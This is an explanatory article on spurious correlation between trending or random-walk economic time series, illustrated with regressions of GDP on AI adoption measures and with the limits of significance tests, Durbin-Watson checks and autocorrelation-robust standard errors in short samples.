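# Spurious correlation in short economic time series and claims about the economic impact of AI

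## The data behind claims about AI and the economy

A spurious correlation is a correlation between two quantities that have no effect on each other. Such correlations are common in economic data because output, wages, patents and share prices all tend to rise over a decade, and any two rising series look related. The problem has mattered more since companies and households adopted artificial intelligence (AI) in large numbers after 2022. Economists, journalists and investors want to know whether AI has changed productivity, wages or growth, and much of the evidence they use consists of short series that rise together.

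*Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, charts three measures that rose between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The share of employed American adults who used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, the share of working hours in which it assisted them from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours they believe it saved them from 1.6% to 2.2%. The post concludes only that, if the trend holds, the savings could appear in productivity statistics in later years. Tsipursky (2026), in *AI's Productivity Is Finally Hitting the Real Economy*, makes a stronger claim. He observes that US business output is trending up while head count has barely moved, and his explanation is that "a growing share of your team has a chatbot open".

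A chart of AI use and US output can show both rising even if AI has no effect on output. US output has risen in most quarters since 1947, and it might have risen in the quarters on the chart without AI. To judge AI's effect, a reader needs to know how output would have changed without it.

### Correlation and regression on six quarters of data

A worked example needs only two public series. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives the share of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for their jobs. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* gives gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces, adjusted for inflation and stated at an annual rate. As of the March 2026 GDP figures, the two series overlap for six quarters.

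| Quarter | Workers using generative AI (%) | Real GDP ($ billion, 2017 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024Q3 | 33.3 | 23,479 |
| 2024Q4 | 31.0 | 23,587 |
| 2025Q1 | 32.7 | 23,548 |
| 2025Q2 | 35.1 | 23,771 |
| 2025Q3 | 37.4 | 24,027 |
| 2025Q4 | 40.7 | 24,066 |

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two series keep to a straight line. For each quarter, take the distance of each series from its own average, multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Dividing by the overall spread of both series puts the result between −1 and 1:

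r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

Here x is AI use, y is GDP, t is the quarter, and a bar marks an average. For the six quarters, r is 0.91.

A regression fits the line yₜ = a + b·xₜ + eₜ, where the error eₜ is the difference between actual GDP and the line in quarter t. The regression coefficient b is the slope. Here it is about 65, meaning that each extra percentage point of workers using AI goes with about $65 billion more GDP. R-squared, the share of the variation in GDP that the line accounts for, is 0.82. The slope's standard error, a measure of its likely sampling error, is about 15. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives a t-statistic of 4.3. The p-value is the probability of a t-statistic at least this far from zero if the true slope were zero and the assumptions of the test held. Here it is 0.012, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical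 significance.

The correlation is still significant, at 0.84 with a p-value of 0.04, if we keep the AI use figures and replace the GDP figures with those for 1994Q3 to 1995Q4. Chatbots could not have raised output thirty years before they existed, so the original result is weaker evidence than it looks on paper.

The p-value is unreliable because the usual tests assume independent errors. Under this assumption, whether GDP was above the fitted line in one quarter should not help predict where it will be in the next, just as one coin toss does not help predict another. Successive quarters of GDP are far from meeting this assumption, because each quarter's economy consists mostly of the previous quarter's factories, workers and customers.

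### Levels, changes and random walks

A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity at regular dates: y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. Its level is the value at a date, and its change, or first difference, is that value minus the previous one:

Δyₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁

The level of GDP in 2025Q4 was $24,066 billion and its change was $39 billion. In the example above, the correlation between AI use and GDP is 0.91 for levels but only 0.04 for changes. The 0.91 came from both series rising over the period, and there is no sign that GDP grew more in the quarters when AI use grew more. AI may still have had an effect, because five changes are unlikely to reveal one of a plausible size.

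Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, k periods back:

ρₖ = corr(yₜ, yₜ₋ₖ)

From 2023 to 2025, the level of US GDP had a correlation of 0.98 with its level one quarter earlier. The correlation between one quarter's change in GDP and the next quarter's change was −0.17. GDP in one quarter can therefore be predicted almost completely from its level in the previous quarter, but the previous change helps very little in predicting the next one.

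A stationary series is one whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. In symbols, for every date t:

mean(yₜ) = μ, var(yₜ) = σ², corr(yₜ, yₜ₋ₖ) = ρₖ

The level of GDP does not meet the first condition, because its average in the 1950s was a small fraction of its average now. Its percentage growth rate comes much closer to meeting all three.

In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a new random step:

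yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

A gambler's running total behaves this way. It has no tendency to return to where it began, and it can wander upwards for a long time with nothing pushing it. A random walk with drift has steps with a non-zero average, c:

yₜ = c + yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Modeling US GDP from 2023 to 2025 as a random walk with drift would give a drift of about $148 billion a quarter. Two unrelated random walks often correlate strongly, even without drift.

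A unit root is the property that a shock to the level never fades. Take a series that carries over a fraction φ of its previous value:

yₜ = φ·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

With φ at 0.5, a shock of 100 leaves 50 after one quarter and 25 after two. With φ at 1, the series is a random walk, which has a unit root, and the full 100 remains permanently. Differencing a random walk leaves only its steps, which are stationary. It is often impossible to tell whether a real series has an exact unit root, and over a few years it may make little visible difference. With φ at 0.95, nearly half of a shock remains after 15 quarters.

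### How short the AI record is

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the record since consumer chatbots arrived covers fifteen full quarters, from 2023Q1 to 2026Q3. Most direct measures of AI use start later than 2023Q1, and the measures with long histories mostly describe older kinds of AI.

| Measure | First value | Frequency | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI use at work, survey of individuals | August 2024 | Quarterly | Nine surveys by August 2026 |
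| AI adoption, Census Bureau survey of firms | September 2023 | Every two weeks | New question wording in November 2025 |
| AI adoption, survey of business executives | November 2025 | Asked once by the end of 2025 | No trend |
| US spending on AI computing, estimated | 2023 | Yearly | Three values |
| Private investment in AI companies | 2013 | Yearly | About a dozen values, mostly from before ChatGPT |
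| US patents on AI | 1976 | By date of patent | Inventions, which firms may never use |

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, date the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use to August 2024. They have repeated it every quarter, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* now combines nine rounds with more than 40,000 respondents. Small differences between figures can still be large relative to the trend. The tracker reports that 5.3% of working hours were spent using generative AI in August 2026, while the FRED Blog reports that 6.3% of hours were assisted by it in the second quarter. The two figures belong in one series only if they share a definition, in which case nearly half of the rise since 2024 disappeared within a quarter.

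The firm survey has a longer run but a break in the middle. The Census Bureau first asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", then in November 2025 began to ask about use in any business function (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). Allen reports growth of 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level of a little under 10% that month. By the end of the year the reported rate was about 18%. At the earlier pace it would have risen by only about one point in that time, so most of the jump must come from the new question. The reported rate jumped by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services. A regression across the break would show a surge in adoption that was mostly due to the change of question. Under the new wording, the rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according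 to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

"Adoption" also covers several different quantities. For the last two months of 2025, Allen compares that 18% of firms with 41% of workers who used generative AI in their jobs and 78% of the labour force working at firms that had adopted some form of AI. He attributes the gaps mainly to what each survey counts. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and the largest firms use AI most. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one survey of workers in which use at work fell and two in which it kept rising. Someone looking for an AI series that moves with output can therefore try several.

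In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Those three values have a correlation of 0.95 with annual GDP, but the p-value is 0.19 because three data points leave only one degree of freedom.

An analyst who needs more data has to go further back and use a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for an unmeasured one. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report, tracks private investment in AI companies from 2013, and the US Patent and Trademark Office has a dataset of AI patents that begins in 1976. These series are long enough for a regression, but a patent on speech recognition from 2005 is weak evidence of what office workers did with a chatbot in 2025.

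Output data have problems too, because the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises GDP as fuller data come in. BEA first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4%. Four weeks later, Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported the new figure of 4.3%. For the last quarter of 2025, BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists successive estimates of 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.5%, and Brown's chart shows 0.2%. One of the five GDP changes in the worked example has since switched sign. The March 2026 figures show output falling in the first quarter of 2025, but Brown's chart shows it growing slightly. Revisions like these barely affect the level of GDP, but they can be as large as the changes in it, so an analyst who uses changes to remove the common trend has much noisier data.

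Comparing AI investment with GDP is also a problem because GDP includes investment. Brown attributes the third-quarter revision partly to business investment in the AI buildout. When a company builds a data centre, the spending counts towards both AI investment and GDP, except for any imported equipment, which the BEA subtracts from GDP. The resulting correlation is real, but it does not show whether AI has made anybody more productive.

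Flat GDP is weak evidence too. Korinek and McKelvey point out that most AI output counts as an intermediate good, which firms use up in making other things, so it nets out of final GDP. They do not think the resulting error is large enough today to change headline figures materially, but much AI activity could still grow very fast without showing up in GDP.

### Three kinds of claim

Published claims about AI's economic effects mostly take one of three forms, and each depends on these data in a different way.

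Some researchers regress economic growth on an AI measure over time, usually patents or investment, for one country or several. This design is vulnerable to spurious correlation between trending series. Each country provides one observation per year or quarter, often between ten and twenty in total, and the p-value is only as reliable as the assumption that these observations are independent.

Others compare the economy before and after ChatGPT, as in a popular chart where share prices and job openings diverge at about the time of its release. This comparison needs only a date, not a data series on AI. Everything else that changed around the end of 2022 is therefore a possible confounder, a third factor that affects both of the things being compared or, in this case, happens to coincide with the event. Timing can also be evidence against a claim. US productivity growth has picked up in recent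 years, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that the pickup likely reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They consider AI's own effect on aggregate productivity small so far, though that estimate also rests on the same few years of data.

The remaining approach compares industries or occupations with one another over the same period. Researchers typically rank them by AI exposure, a score for how many of their tasks AI could perform or assist, and test whether employment, wages or output changed differently where the score is high. A few years of data can then supply hundreds of comparisons. This method removes the effect of shocks that hit every occupation equally, but not of those that hit programmers harder than plumbers. Exposure is also a loose proxy for use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in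 *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the scores explain some of the variation in adoption across occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. In most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so the average for a highly exposed occupation includes more non-users than users, and even a sizeable effect on the users could look small.

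## Why unrelated trending series correlate

A regression of output on AI investment over a dozen years compares two rising series. Statisticians call such a regression spurious if it shows a significant relation between unrelated series because both trend or wander. A trending series follows a steady line with some noise around it, while a wandering series behaves like a random walk. Most economic series do some of both.

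### Two steady trends

Suppose two series each rise by a per year, with independent noise of standard deviation s around the line:

xₜ = a·t + uₜ and yₜ = a·t + vₜ

The whole numbers from 1 to n have a variance of (n² − 1)/12, so over n years the trend a·t has a variance of

V = a²(n² − 1)/12

The covariance of x and y is the average product of their distances from their own means. The shared trend contributes V to it. The noise contributes nothing on average, because u and v are independent. Each series has a variance of about V + s², the trend's variance plus the noise's. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

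r ≈ V / (V + s²)

Over 15 years, (n² − 1)/12 is 18.7. If the yearly rise equals the noise (a = s), the expected correlation is about 0.95. If the yearly rise is 0.3 times the noise, each series falls in about four years out of ten and the trend is hard to see on a chart. The expected correlation is still about 0.63. With 15 observations, a correlation above 0.51 is statistically significant at the 5% level under the usual test.

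The units do not matter because the formula depends only on the ratio of a to s. If the two series have different ratios, the expected correlation is the geometric mean of their values of V/(V + s²). If one series rises and the other falls, the correlation is the same size but negative.

Unrelated trending series correlate more strongly over longer periods, because the variance of the trend grows with the square of the number of years while the variance of the noise stays the same. If both series rise each year by 0.3 standard deviations of their noise, their expected correlation is 0.43 over 10 years, 0.63 over 15, 0.82 over 25 and 0.95 over 50.

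Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, simulated two unrelated trending series 10,000 times with a yearly rise of 0.2s. With 50 observations, the usual test found a significant relation in every run. When only one of the series had a trend, the test gave a false positive in about 4% of runs, close to the expected 5%.

They then added the date to the regression as a second explanatory variable. The regression then tested whether y was above its trend line when x was above its own, and false positives fell back to 5%. This worked because the trends were perfectly straight and the noise was independent from year to year. When each year's noise included 90% of the previous year's noise, more than 40% of runs with 100 observations still gave false positives, even with the date included. Such noise is close to a random walk, the second mechanism.

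### Yule's nonsense correlations

The statistician George Udny Yule described the problem in his presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society in November 1925. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926), he compared the share of English marriages that the Church of England conducted from 1866 to 1911 with the English death rate over the same years. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. If the 46 years had been independent observations of unrelated quantities, a correlation this large would have been more than six standard errors from zero, and the odds against it would have been many millions to one.

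Yule observed that a determined person could explain the result by arguing that scientific thinking spread after 1866, so fewer couples married in church, and that scientific progress also lowered mortality. He thought this explanation was absurd, and he was also dissatisfied with the standard reply that both series depended on time, writing that he could not "regard time per se as a causal factor". He considered the correlation a fluke that would vanish over a much longer record, and concluded that the formula for the standard error was very badly wrong.

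To show how a fluke could be so common, Yule drew two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is exactly zero. But over a short stretch, each wave looks like a nearly straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 if both lines slope the same way and close to −1 if they slope in opposite directions. He then calculated how often each correlation would occur if the stretch began at a random point. For a stretch of a tenth of a cycle, the most frequent correlations were close to +1 and −1, the values farthest from the true correlation of zero.

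Economic series are not regular waves, so Yule needed to know what property of the waves produced this result. He found that adding up random changes produces a milder version of it. If the first value in a random walk of ten is above the average of the ten, the next few will probably be above it too, because each value is the previous one plus a random change. Later values must then fall below the average. Yule calculated that if the first value is 1 unit above the average, the expected deviations of the second, third and fourth are 0.68, 0.40 and 0.16, and that of the tenth is −0.58. If the ten values were independent draws, the other nine would each have an expected deviation of −0.11, so they would show no expected trend.

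Any short stretch of a random walk tends to slope up or down. Two unrelated stretches therefore tend to correlate, positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they slope in opposite directions.

Yule checked by hand how strongly unrelated series correlate. He first drew cards from a shuffled double pack, counting black cards as positive and red as negative, and calculated 600 correlations between sets of ten independent draws. Only 34 were beyond ±0.6. He then drew numbered counters from a bag, used their running totals to form 600 pairs of random walks of length ten, and found 190 correlations beyond ±0.6. The standard deviation of the correlations was 0.32 for the independent draws and 0.51 for the random walks.

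He also considered smoother series, in which the changes are autocorrelated, so growth in one year tends to continue into the next. The early spread of a new technology often follows this pattern. Such series trend much more strongly, and he expected correlations between them to cluster near +1 and −1, as they had for the waves.

Hassler and Hosseinkouchack (2021) offer another explanation in *Understanding nonsense correlation between (independent) random walks in finite samples*: unrelated random walks have long spells in which they happen to move together. They calculate that over 25 steps, the longest spell in which two walks move always in the same direction or always in opposite directions lasts five steps on average, with an 85% chance of lasting at least four.

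Such spells can explain only part of the correlation. Each doubling of the record adds just one step to the longest spell, so over 400 steps the longest spell averages nine steps, about 2% of the record. Yet in their simulations the average correlation, ignoring sign, is 0.42 for both 25 and 400 steps. The steps of the two walks also contain the same spells as the levels, but correlations between the steps behave normally. The levels correlate because each one includes every past step, so a chance movement early in the record affects every later value.

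### Granger and Newbold's simulations

Half a century after Yule, economists were still publishing regressions of one trending series on another. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Clive Granger and Paul Newbold of the University of Nottingham wrote that they could easily quote published equations with an R-squared of 0.997 whose errors were plainly autocorrelated. They used a computer to find out how often such a result would appear when the series were unrelated.

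A simulation study generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each with 50 values and no drift, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The usual test at the 5% level found a significant relation in 76 of the 100 pairs, when about 5 would be expected.

With independent observations and no true relation, the average size of the t-statistic would be about 0.8, but in the simulations it was 4.5. The usual formula therefore understated the slope's standard error by a factor of about 5.6. Granger and Newbold concluded that for series like these, researchers should require a t-value of about 11.2 instead of the usual 2. Seven of their 100 unrelated pairs had a t-value above 11, so even this threshold is not especially strict.

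Adding explanatory variables raised the false positive rate. Granger and Newbold regressed one random walk on up to five others, all unrelated to it and to one another, and tested whether they jointly explained any of its variation. The relation was statistically significant in 93% of runs with three explanatory variables and in 96% with five. The average R-squared, adjusted for the number of variables, rose from 0.26 with one variable to 0.59 with five. A regression of GDP on AI patents, education, trade and investment can therefore fit well even if none of the four affects GDP, provided that all five series behave like random walks.

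The econometrician Peter Phillips later explained this mathematically in *New Tools for Understanding Spurious Regressions* (1998). He extended a classical theorem about approximating curves with polynomials to show that a regression on enough random walks, suitably weighted, can reproduce almost any continuous path. The good fit comes from the flexibility of the explanatory variables, whether or not they have any economic connection with the outcome.

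When Granger and Newbold ran the same regressions on changes, 2% to 10% of runs showed a significant relation, about as expected from 100 repetitions of a valid test. They also cited an example from real data, D. K. Sheppard's study of annual British consumption from 1947 to 1962. Regressing the level of consumption on autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) and the money stock gave an adjusted R-squared of 0.99, while the same regression on changes gave −0.03. Sheppard had 16 observations, about as many as there are quarters since the release of ChatGPT.

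### Why the t-statistic grows with the sample

A natural response to these results is to ask for more data. In 1986 Phillips proved that for random walks this does not help. The reason is visible in the formula that connects the t-statistic to the correlation:

t = r·√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

When observations are independent and the two series are unrelated, r shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n. This offsets the √(n − 2) in the formula for t, so t stays about the same size whatever the sample size. When the two series are unrelated random walks, r does not shrink, and t grows with the square root of n. For example, a correlation of 0.41 gives a t-value of 1.6 with 15 observations, 3.1 with 50 and 14 with 1,000.

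The correlation between two unrelated random walks does not shrink as the series get longer, because a random walk looks much the same at every scale. A walk makes larger and slower swings over 1,000 steps than over 50, but its chart is statistically like that of the shorter walk once shrunk to the same size. Two long walks are therefore as likely as two short ones to trend together across the whole chart. A longer record still contains only one pair of chance trends, rather than many independent pairs that would cancel out.

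McCallum (2010), in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, simulated unrelated random walks and, using the usual 5% test, found a significant relation in 67% of runs with 50 observations, 77% with 100 and 93% with 1,000.

Yule had left open how the correlations would be distributed in a very long record. Philip Ernst, Larry Shepp and Abraham Wyner answered part of this question in 2017 by calculating that their variance approaches 0.2405 (a standard deviation of about 0.49). Ernst, Rogers and Zhou (2025) then approximated the whole distribution in *Yule's "nonsense correlation"*. It is almost flat between −0.5 and 0.5, so for two unrelated random walks a correlation of 0.4 is nearly as likely as zero.

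Based on the area under their curve, half of all pairs of unrelated driftless random walks have a correlation beyond ±0.41, about 40% have one beyond ±0.5, and between 7% and 8% have one beyond ±0.8. Only 5% go beyond about ±0.83, so a correlation between two such series has to be stronger than that to be significant at the 5% level. For long records, this threshold does not depend on the length of the record.

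Output, patents and share prices usually have drift as well. Their drift acts like the steady trend above, and their random steps act as the noise around it. If each series has an average step of c and its steps have a standard deviation of σ, the same algebra gives an expected correlation of

r ≈ n·c² / (n·c² + 2σ²)

When two independent random walks have the same drift per period (c), and that drift equals the standard deviation of their random steps (σ), their correlation is about 0.88 for 15 observations and 0.96 for 50. The correlation approaches 1 as the series get longer, whereas correlations between random walks without drift stay scattered around zero.

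The effect of a longer sample therefore depends on the kind of unrelated series. The table combines the results above with McCallum's simulations of stationary autocorrelated series.

| Two unrelated series | Correlation as the record lengthens | False positives from the usual 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values | Shrinks to zero | 5% at any length |
| Stationary, each value carrying over 80% of the last | Shrinks to zero | 34% at 50 observations, 36% at 1,000 |
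| Random walks without drift | Stays scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.49 | 67% at 50 observations, 93% at 1,000 |
| Steady trends, or random walks with drift | Approaches +1 or −1 | Approaches 100% |

In the stationary case, the spurious correlation shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, but the test remains unreliable because its standard error is still too small by a constant factor. In the last two rows, more data fix neither problem. Ventosa-Santaulària (2009), a review of this literature, adds that series with long memory and series whose trend breaks partway through also produce spurious regressions. Arguing that GDP is not exactly a random walk therefore does not rule out the problem.

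### Rank correlations, distance correlation and permutation tests

A few extreme values can dominate the ordinary correlation coefficient, and analysts concerned about this often use more robust measures. In November 2026 the statisticians Zhongming Xie and Liping Zhu proved that several common robust measures, like the ordinary coefficient, fail for random walks.

The first group is rank correlations, which replace each value with its rank by size. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. Kendall's tau compares how often the two series moved in the same direction with how often they moved in opposite directions, across all pairs of dates. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) showed that neither measure converges to zero as the series get longer. The variance of rho approaches 0.222, slightly below the 0.241 of the ordinary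 correlation. The variance of tau approaches 0.108, but this is not directly comparable with the figure for rho because tau usually takes smaller values. In simulations with 2,000 observations, the standard 5% tests for rho and tau found a significant relation in about 94% of unrelated pairs.

Using ranks does not remove the correlation, because it comes from the trends rather than from extreme values. If two series both rise for most of the record, late dates rank high in both and early dates rank low in both, just as with the original values.

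Distance correlation can detect more kinds of relationship, including curved ones. When observations are independent of one another, its true value is zero only if the two quantities are unrelated in every way. It compares pairs of dates and measures whether those with very different values in one series also have very different values in the other. In random walks they usually do, because both series have had longer to move between distant dates. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, found that the average distance correlation between unrelated walks was about 0.50 at every length from 50 to 5,000 observations. For the steps of the same walks, it fell from 0.24 to 0.03 over the same range.

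Permutation tests are popular because they seem to need few assumptions. The analyst shuffles the dates of one series many times, recalculates the correlation after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as strong as the original. Zhu and Xie applied this test to the distance correlation of 300 pairs of unrelated random walks at each of three lengths. The correlation was significant in 94% of the pairs with 100 observations and in all of the pairs with 500 or 2,000. Shuffling turns a wandering series into one that jumps about at random, which usually weakens its correlation with the other series, so the original correlation between almost any two random walks looks significant by comparison. When Zhu and Xie applied the same test to the steps of the walks, which are already in random order, the false positive rate was about 5%.

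All of these tests assume that chance correlations shrink as the number of observations grows, so their thresholds for significance fall towards zero. This assumption fails for random walks, whose correlations do not shrink with more observations. At 2,000 observations, Spearman's test treats any correlation beyond ±0.044 as significant, although more than a third of unrelated pairs have one beyond ±0.5.

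Xie and Zhu show that a fixed threshold taken from simulated random walks, about 0.81 for Spearman's rho, brings the false positive rate back to 5%. To use this threshold, the analyst has to know that the series are random walks without drift. The corrected test can also miss a real connection. In one of Xie and Zhu's examples, each step of one walk depends entirely on the size of the matching step in the other, yet the test detects the relation no more often than it would by chance.

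### What changes when the series is short

Most of this theory describes long records, while claims about AI usually rest on 10 to 25 observations. *Yule's "nonsense correlation" for Gaussian random walks* (Ernst, Huang and Viens, 2021) gives an exact formula for the variance of the correlation at any length. Hassler and Hosseinkouchack's reported averages suggest that the distribution is already close to its long-run form at 25 observations. It is therefore reasonable to apply Ernst, Rogers and Zhou's curve to short series and compare it with the correlation that the usual test requires at each length.

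| Observations | Correlation needed to pass the usual 5% test | Unrelated random walks that pass | t-value that would hold false positives to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 24% | 4.3 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 38% | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 47% | 6.4 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 52% | 7.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 66% | 10.4 |

The last row agrees well with the simulations by McCallum, who found 67% false positives, and by Granger and Newbold, who proposed a t-value of 11.2. The first row is probably a little low, since about 28% of the random walks that Yule made with his counters would pass the usual test at ten observations. All the figures are for walks without drift, and two series that drift strongly will pass more often.

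The usual test's false positive rate in the table falls as the series gets shorter, from about two-thirds with 50 observations to about 38% with 15. The correlations are about the same size at both lengths, but with fewer observations a correlation must be larger to pass the test. Spurious correlation is therefore not caused by the shortness of the record.

What a short record takes away is the means of detecting the problem. A spurious regression normally leaves a symptom in its errors. If y wanders for reasons that have nothing to do with x, it will stay above the fitted line for a long stretch and then below it for another. The standard check is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares the size of the changes in the error with the size of the error itself:

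d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ²

A Durbin-Watson statistic (d) near 2 means that successive errors in a regression are unrelated, and a value near 0 means that each error is almost the same as the one before. In Granger and Newbold's regressions of one random walk on another, d averaged 0.32.

McCallum's argument in "Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?" rests on low values of the Durbin-Watson statistic, d. In his simulations with 50 observations, d was below 1 in 99.5% of the regressions between unrelated random walks. He argues that anyone with basic training in econometrics would not accept such a result as it stood, but would estimate how much of each error carries over into the next, correct for it, and run the regression again. When McCallum did this, false positives fell from 67% to 8.8% with 50 observations and from 93% to 5.3% with 1,000.

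McCallum's argument is a good one for long series, and it means that trending variables alone are not a reason to dismiss a time-series regression. A reader can ask whether the researchers checked the errors and how they dealt with any problems they found. But McCallum's shortest series had 50 observations, and both steps work less well with fewer.

A low Durbin-Watson statistic (d), the usual symptom of a spurious regression, is harder to detect in short series. The errors in a spurious regression wander further from zero as the series lengthens, so d falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Scaling Granger and Newbold's average of 0.32 to 15 observations gives a d of about 1. In the standard table for 15 observations and one explanatory variable, d is evidence of autocorrelation only if it is below 1.08, and values from there up to 1.36 are inconclusive.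 A large share of spurious regressions on 15 quarters of data would therefore show no clear sign of autocorrelation.

The regression of GDP on AI use over six quarters shows no sign of positive autocorrelation in its residuals. Its Durbin–Watson statistic is 2.4, and only values well below 2 would suggest that problem. An analyst following McCallum's advice would therefore find no reason to correct the p-value of 0.012. But both series trended upward. GDP rose by an average of $117 billion a quarter (standard deviation $124 billion), and AI use rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points (standard deviation 2.2). Two unrelated random walks with these average changes and standard deviations would have an expected correlation of about 0.65 over six quarters, but the usual test compares the observed correlation of 0.91 with an expected correlation of zero.

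The correction also becomes less reliable when series are short. It depends on an estimate of how much of each error carries over to the next, which is hard to obtain from a few observations. Each new value of a highly autocorrelated series mostly repeats the last, so the effective sample size is much smaller than n. McCallum's corrected false positive rate was close to 5% for long series but rose to 6.6% with 100 observations and 8.8% with 50, and the series on AI are shorter still. The rate was higher for random walks with added short-lived noise, which resemble many economic statistics before revision. With 50 observations of these series, the simple correction left false positives in 17% of runs, and a more elaborate one designed for this kind of noise left them in 14%.

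## How little information a short series holds

Fifteen quarterly values of a slow-moving series contain much less information than fifteen independent observations. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the autocorrelated ones. Economists have standard errors designed to account for this loss of information, but these work badly in short samples, and some common ways of preparing data make the loss harder to see.

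### Effective sample size

Suppose x and y are unrelated and have no trend. Each carries over a fixed fraction of its previous value and adds a new random shock, which makes it a first-order autoregressive series. The fraction, p for x and q for y, is also the autocorrelation of the series one period back. If both series have a mean of zero and a variance of one, their correlation is roughly the average of their products:

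r ≈ (1/n)·Σxₜyₜ

Over many such pairs of series, r averages zero. How widely it scatters depends on whether the products at different dates resemble one another. Values of x that are k periods apart have a correlation of pᵏ, and values of y have one of qᵏ. Because the series are unrelated, the products have a correlation of (pq)ᵏ. In a long series nearly every date has neighbours on both sides, so

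var(r) ≈ (1/n)·[1 + 2pq + 2(pq)² + 2(pq)³ + …] = (1/n)·(1 + pq)/(1 − pq)

Granger and Newbold take this formula from the statistician Maurice Kendall. With independent observations the variance would be about 1/n, so the effective sample size is

n* = n(1 − pq)/(1 + pq)

For 20 observations with autocorrelations p and q both at 0.9, pq is 0.81 and the effective sample size n* is 20 × 0.19/1.81, or about 2. Since r averages zero for unrelated series, the expected R-squared equals the variance of r, about 0.47. On average, two unrelated series would appear to explain nearly half of each other's variation.

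The formula depends on the product of p and q, so no information is lost if either series has no autocorrelation. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998) simulated this case in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*. When one series had independent values, the usual 5% test gave false positives in about 5% of runs, even if the other series was a random walk.

Kendall's formula is an approximation that works well at low autocorrelation but poorly near a unit root. Ernst and Huang (2025) derive the exact variance in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation of two AR(1) processes*. For 20 observations with an autocorrelation of 0.1, it is within 5% of Kendall's figure. But when p and q are 1, Kendall's formula gives an effective sample size of zero and an infinite variance, which is impossible for a correlation. The true variance for long random walks is 0.2405,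 about what four or five independent observations would give.

The formula is inaccurate for the example with 0.9 because its derivation assumes a long series with a known mean, and 20 slow-moving values meet neither condition. A calculation for exactly 20 observations puts the expected R-squared at about 0.18, equivalent to roughly six independent observations instead of the two the formula gives. Six is still a small fraction of 20, and a trend in both series would raise the expected R-squared further, because r would no longer average zero.

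### Autocorrelation-robust standard errors

Many published regressions report standard errors meant to allow for autocorrelation. Economists call them heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC) or robust (HAR) standard errors. Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published the most common version in 1987.

The analyst fits the regression line and multiplies each quarter's error by the distance of x from its mean in that quarter:

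zₜ = (xₜ − x̄)·eₜ

The estimated slope misses the true slope by the sum of the z's divided by Σ(xₜ − x̄)², if e is the true error. Its standard error therefore depends on how much that sum varies. Write γₖ for the covariance of z with its own value k quarters earlier. Then

var(Σzₜ) = n·[γ₀ + 2Σ(1 − k/n)·γₖ]

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. The simplest standard errors keep only γ₀, as if each quarter were independent. Newey and West estimate the covariances from the data and add them up to a maximum lag S, with weights that decline in a straight line:

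Ω = γ₀ + 2Σ[1 − k/(S + 1)]·γₖ, for k from 1 to S

The standard error of the slope is then √(nΩ)/Σ(xₜ − x̄)².

In short samples this estimate is usually too small, partly because the sum is cut off at S. A common textbook rule sets S at 0.75 times the cube root of n, or two lags for 15 observations. If x and the error both have an autocorrelation of 0.9, the full sum in brackets is about 6.7 times γ₀. The two-lag version is only 2.5 times γ₀ even if every covariance in it is exactly right, so the standard error is about 60% of the size it should be.

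The covariances also tend to come out too low. The analyst does not know the true errors and has to use distances from the fitted line, which has already tilted to follow any chance trend in the sample. *HAR Inference* (Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) measured the combined effect in simulations with 200 observations. When z had an autocorrelation of 0.7, the textbook version of the Newey–West test gave false positives in 18.0% of runs instead of 5%. Computing the errors with the slope assumed to be zero reduced the rate to 14.9%, so the fitted line accounted for some but not most of the problem.

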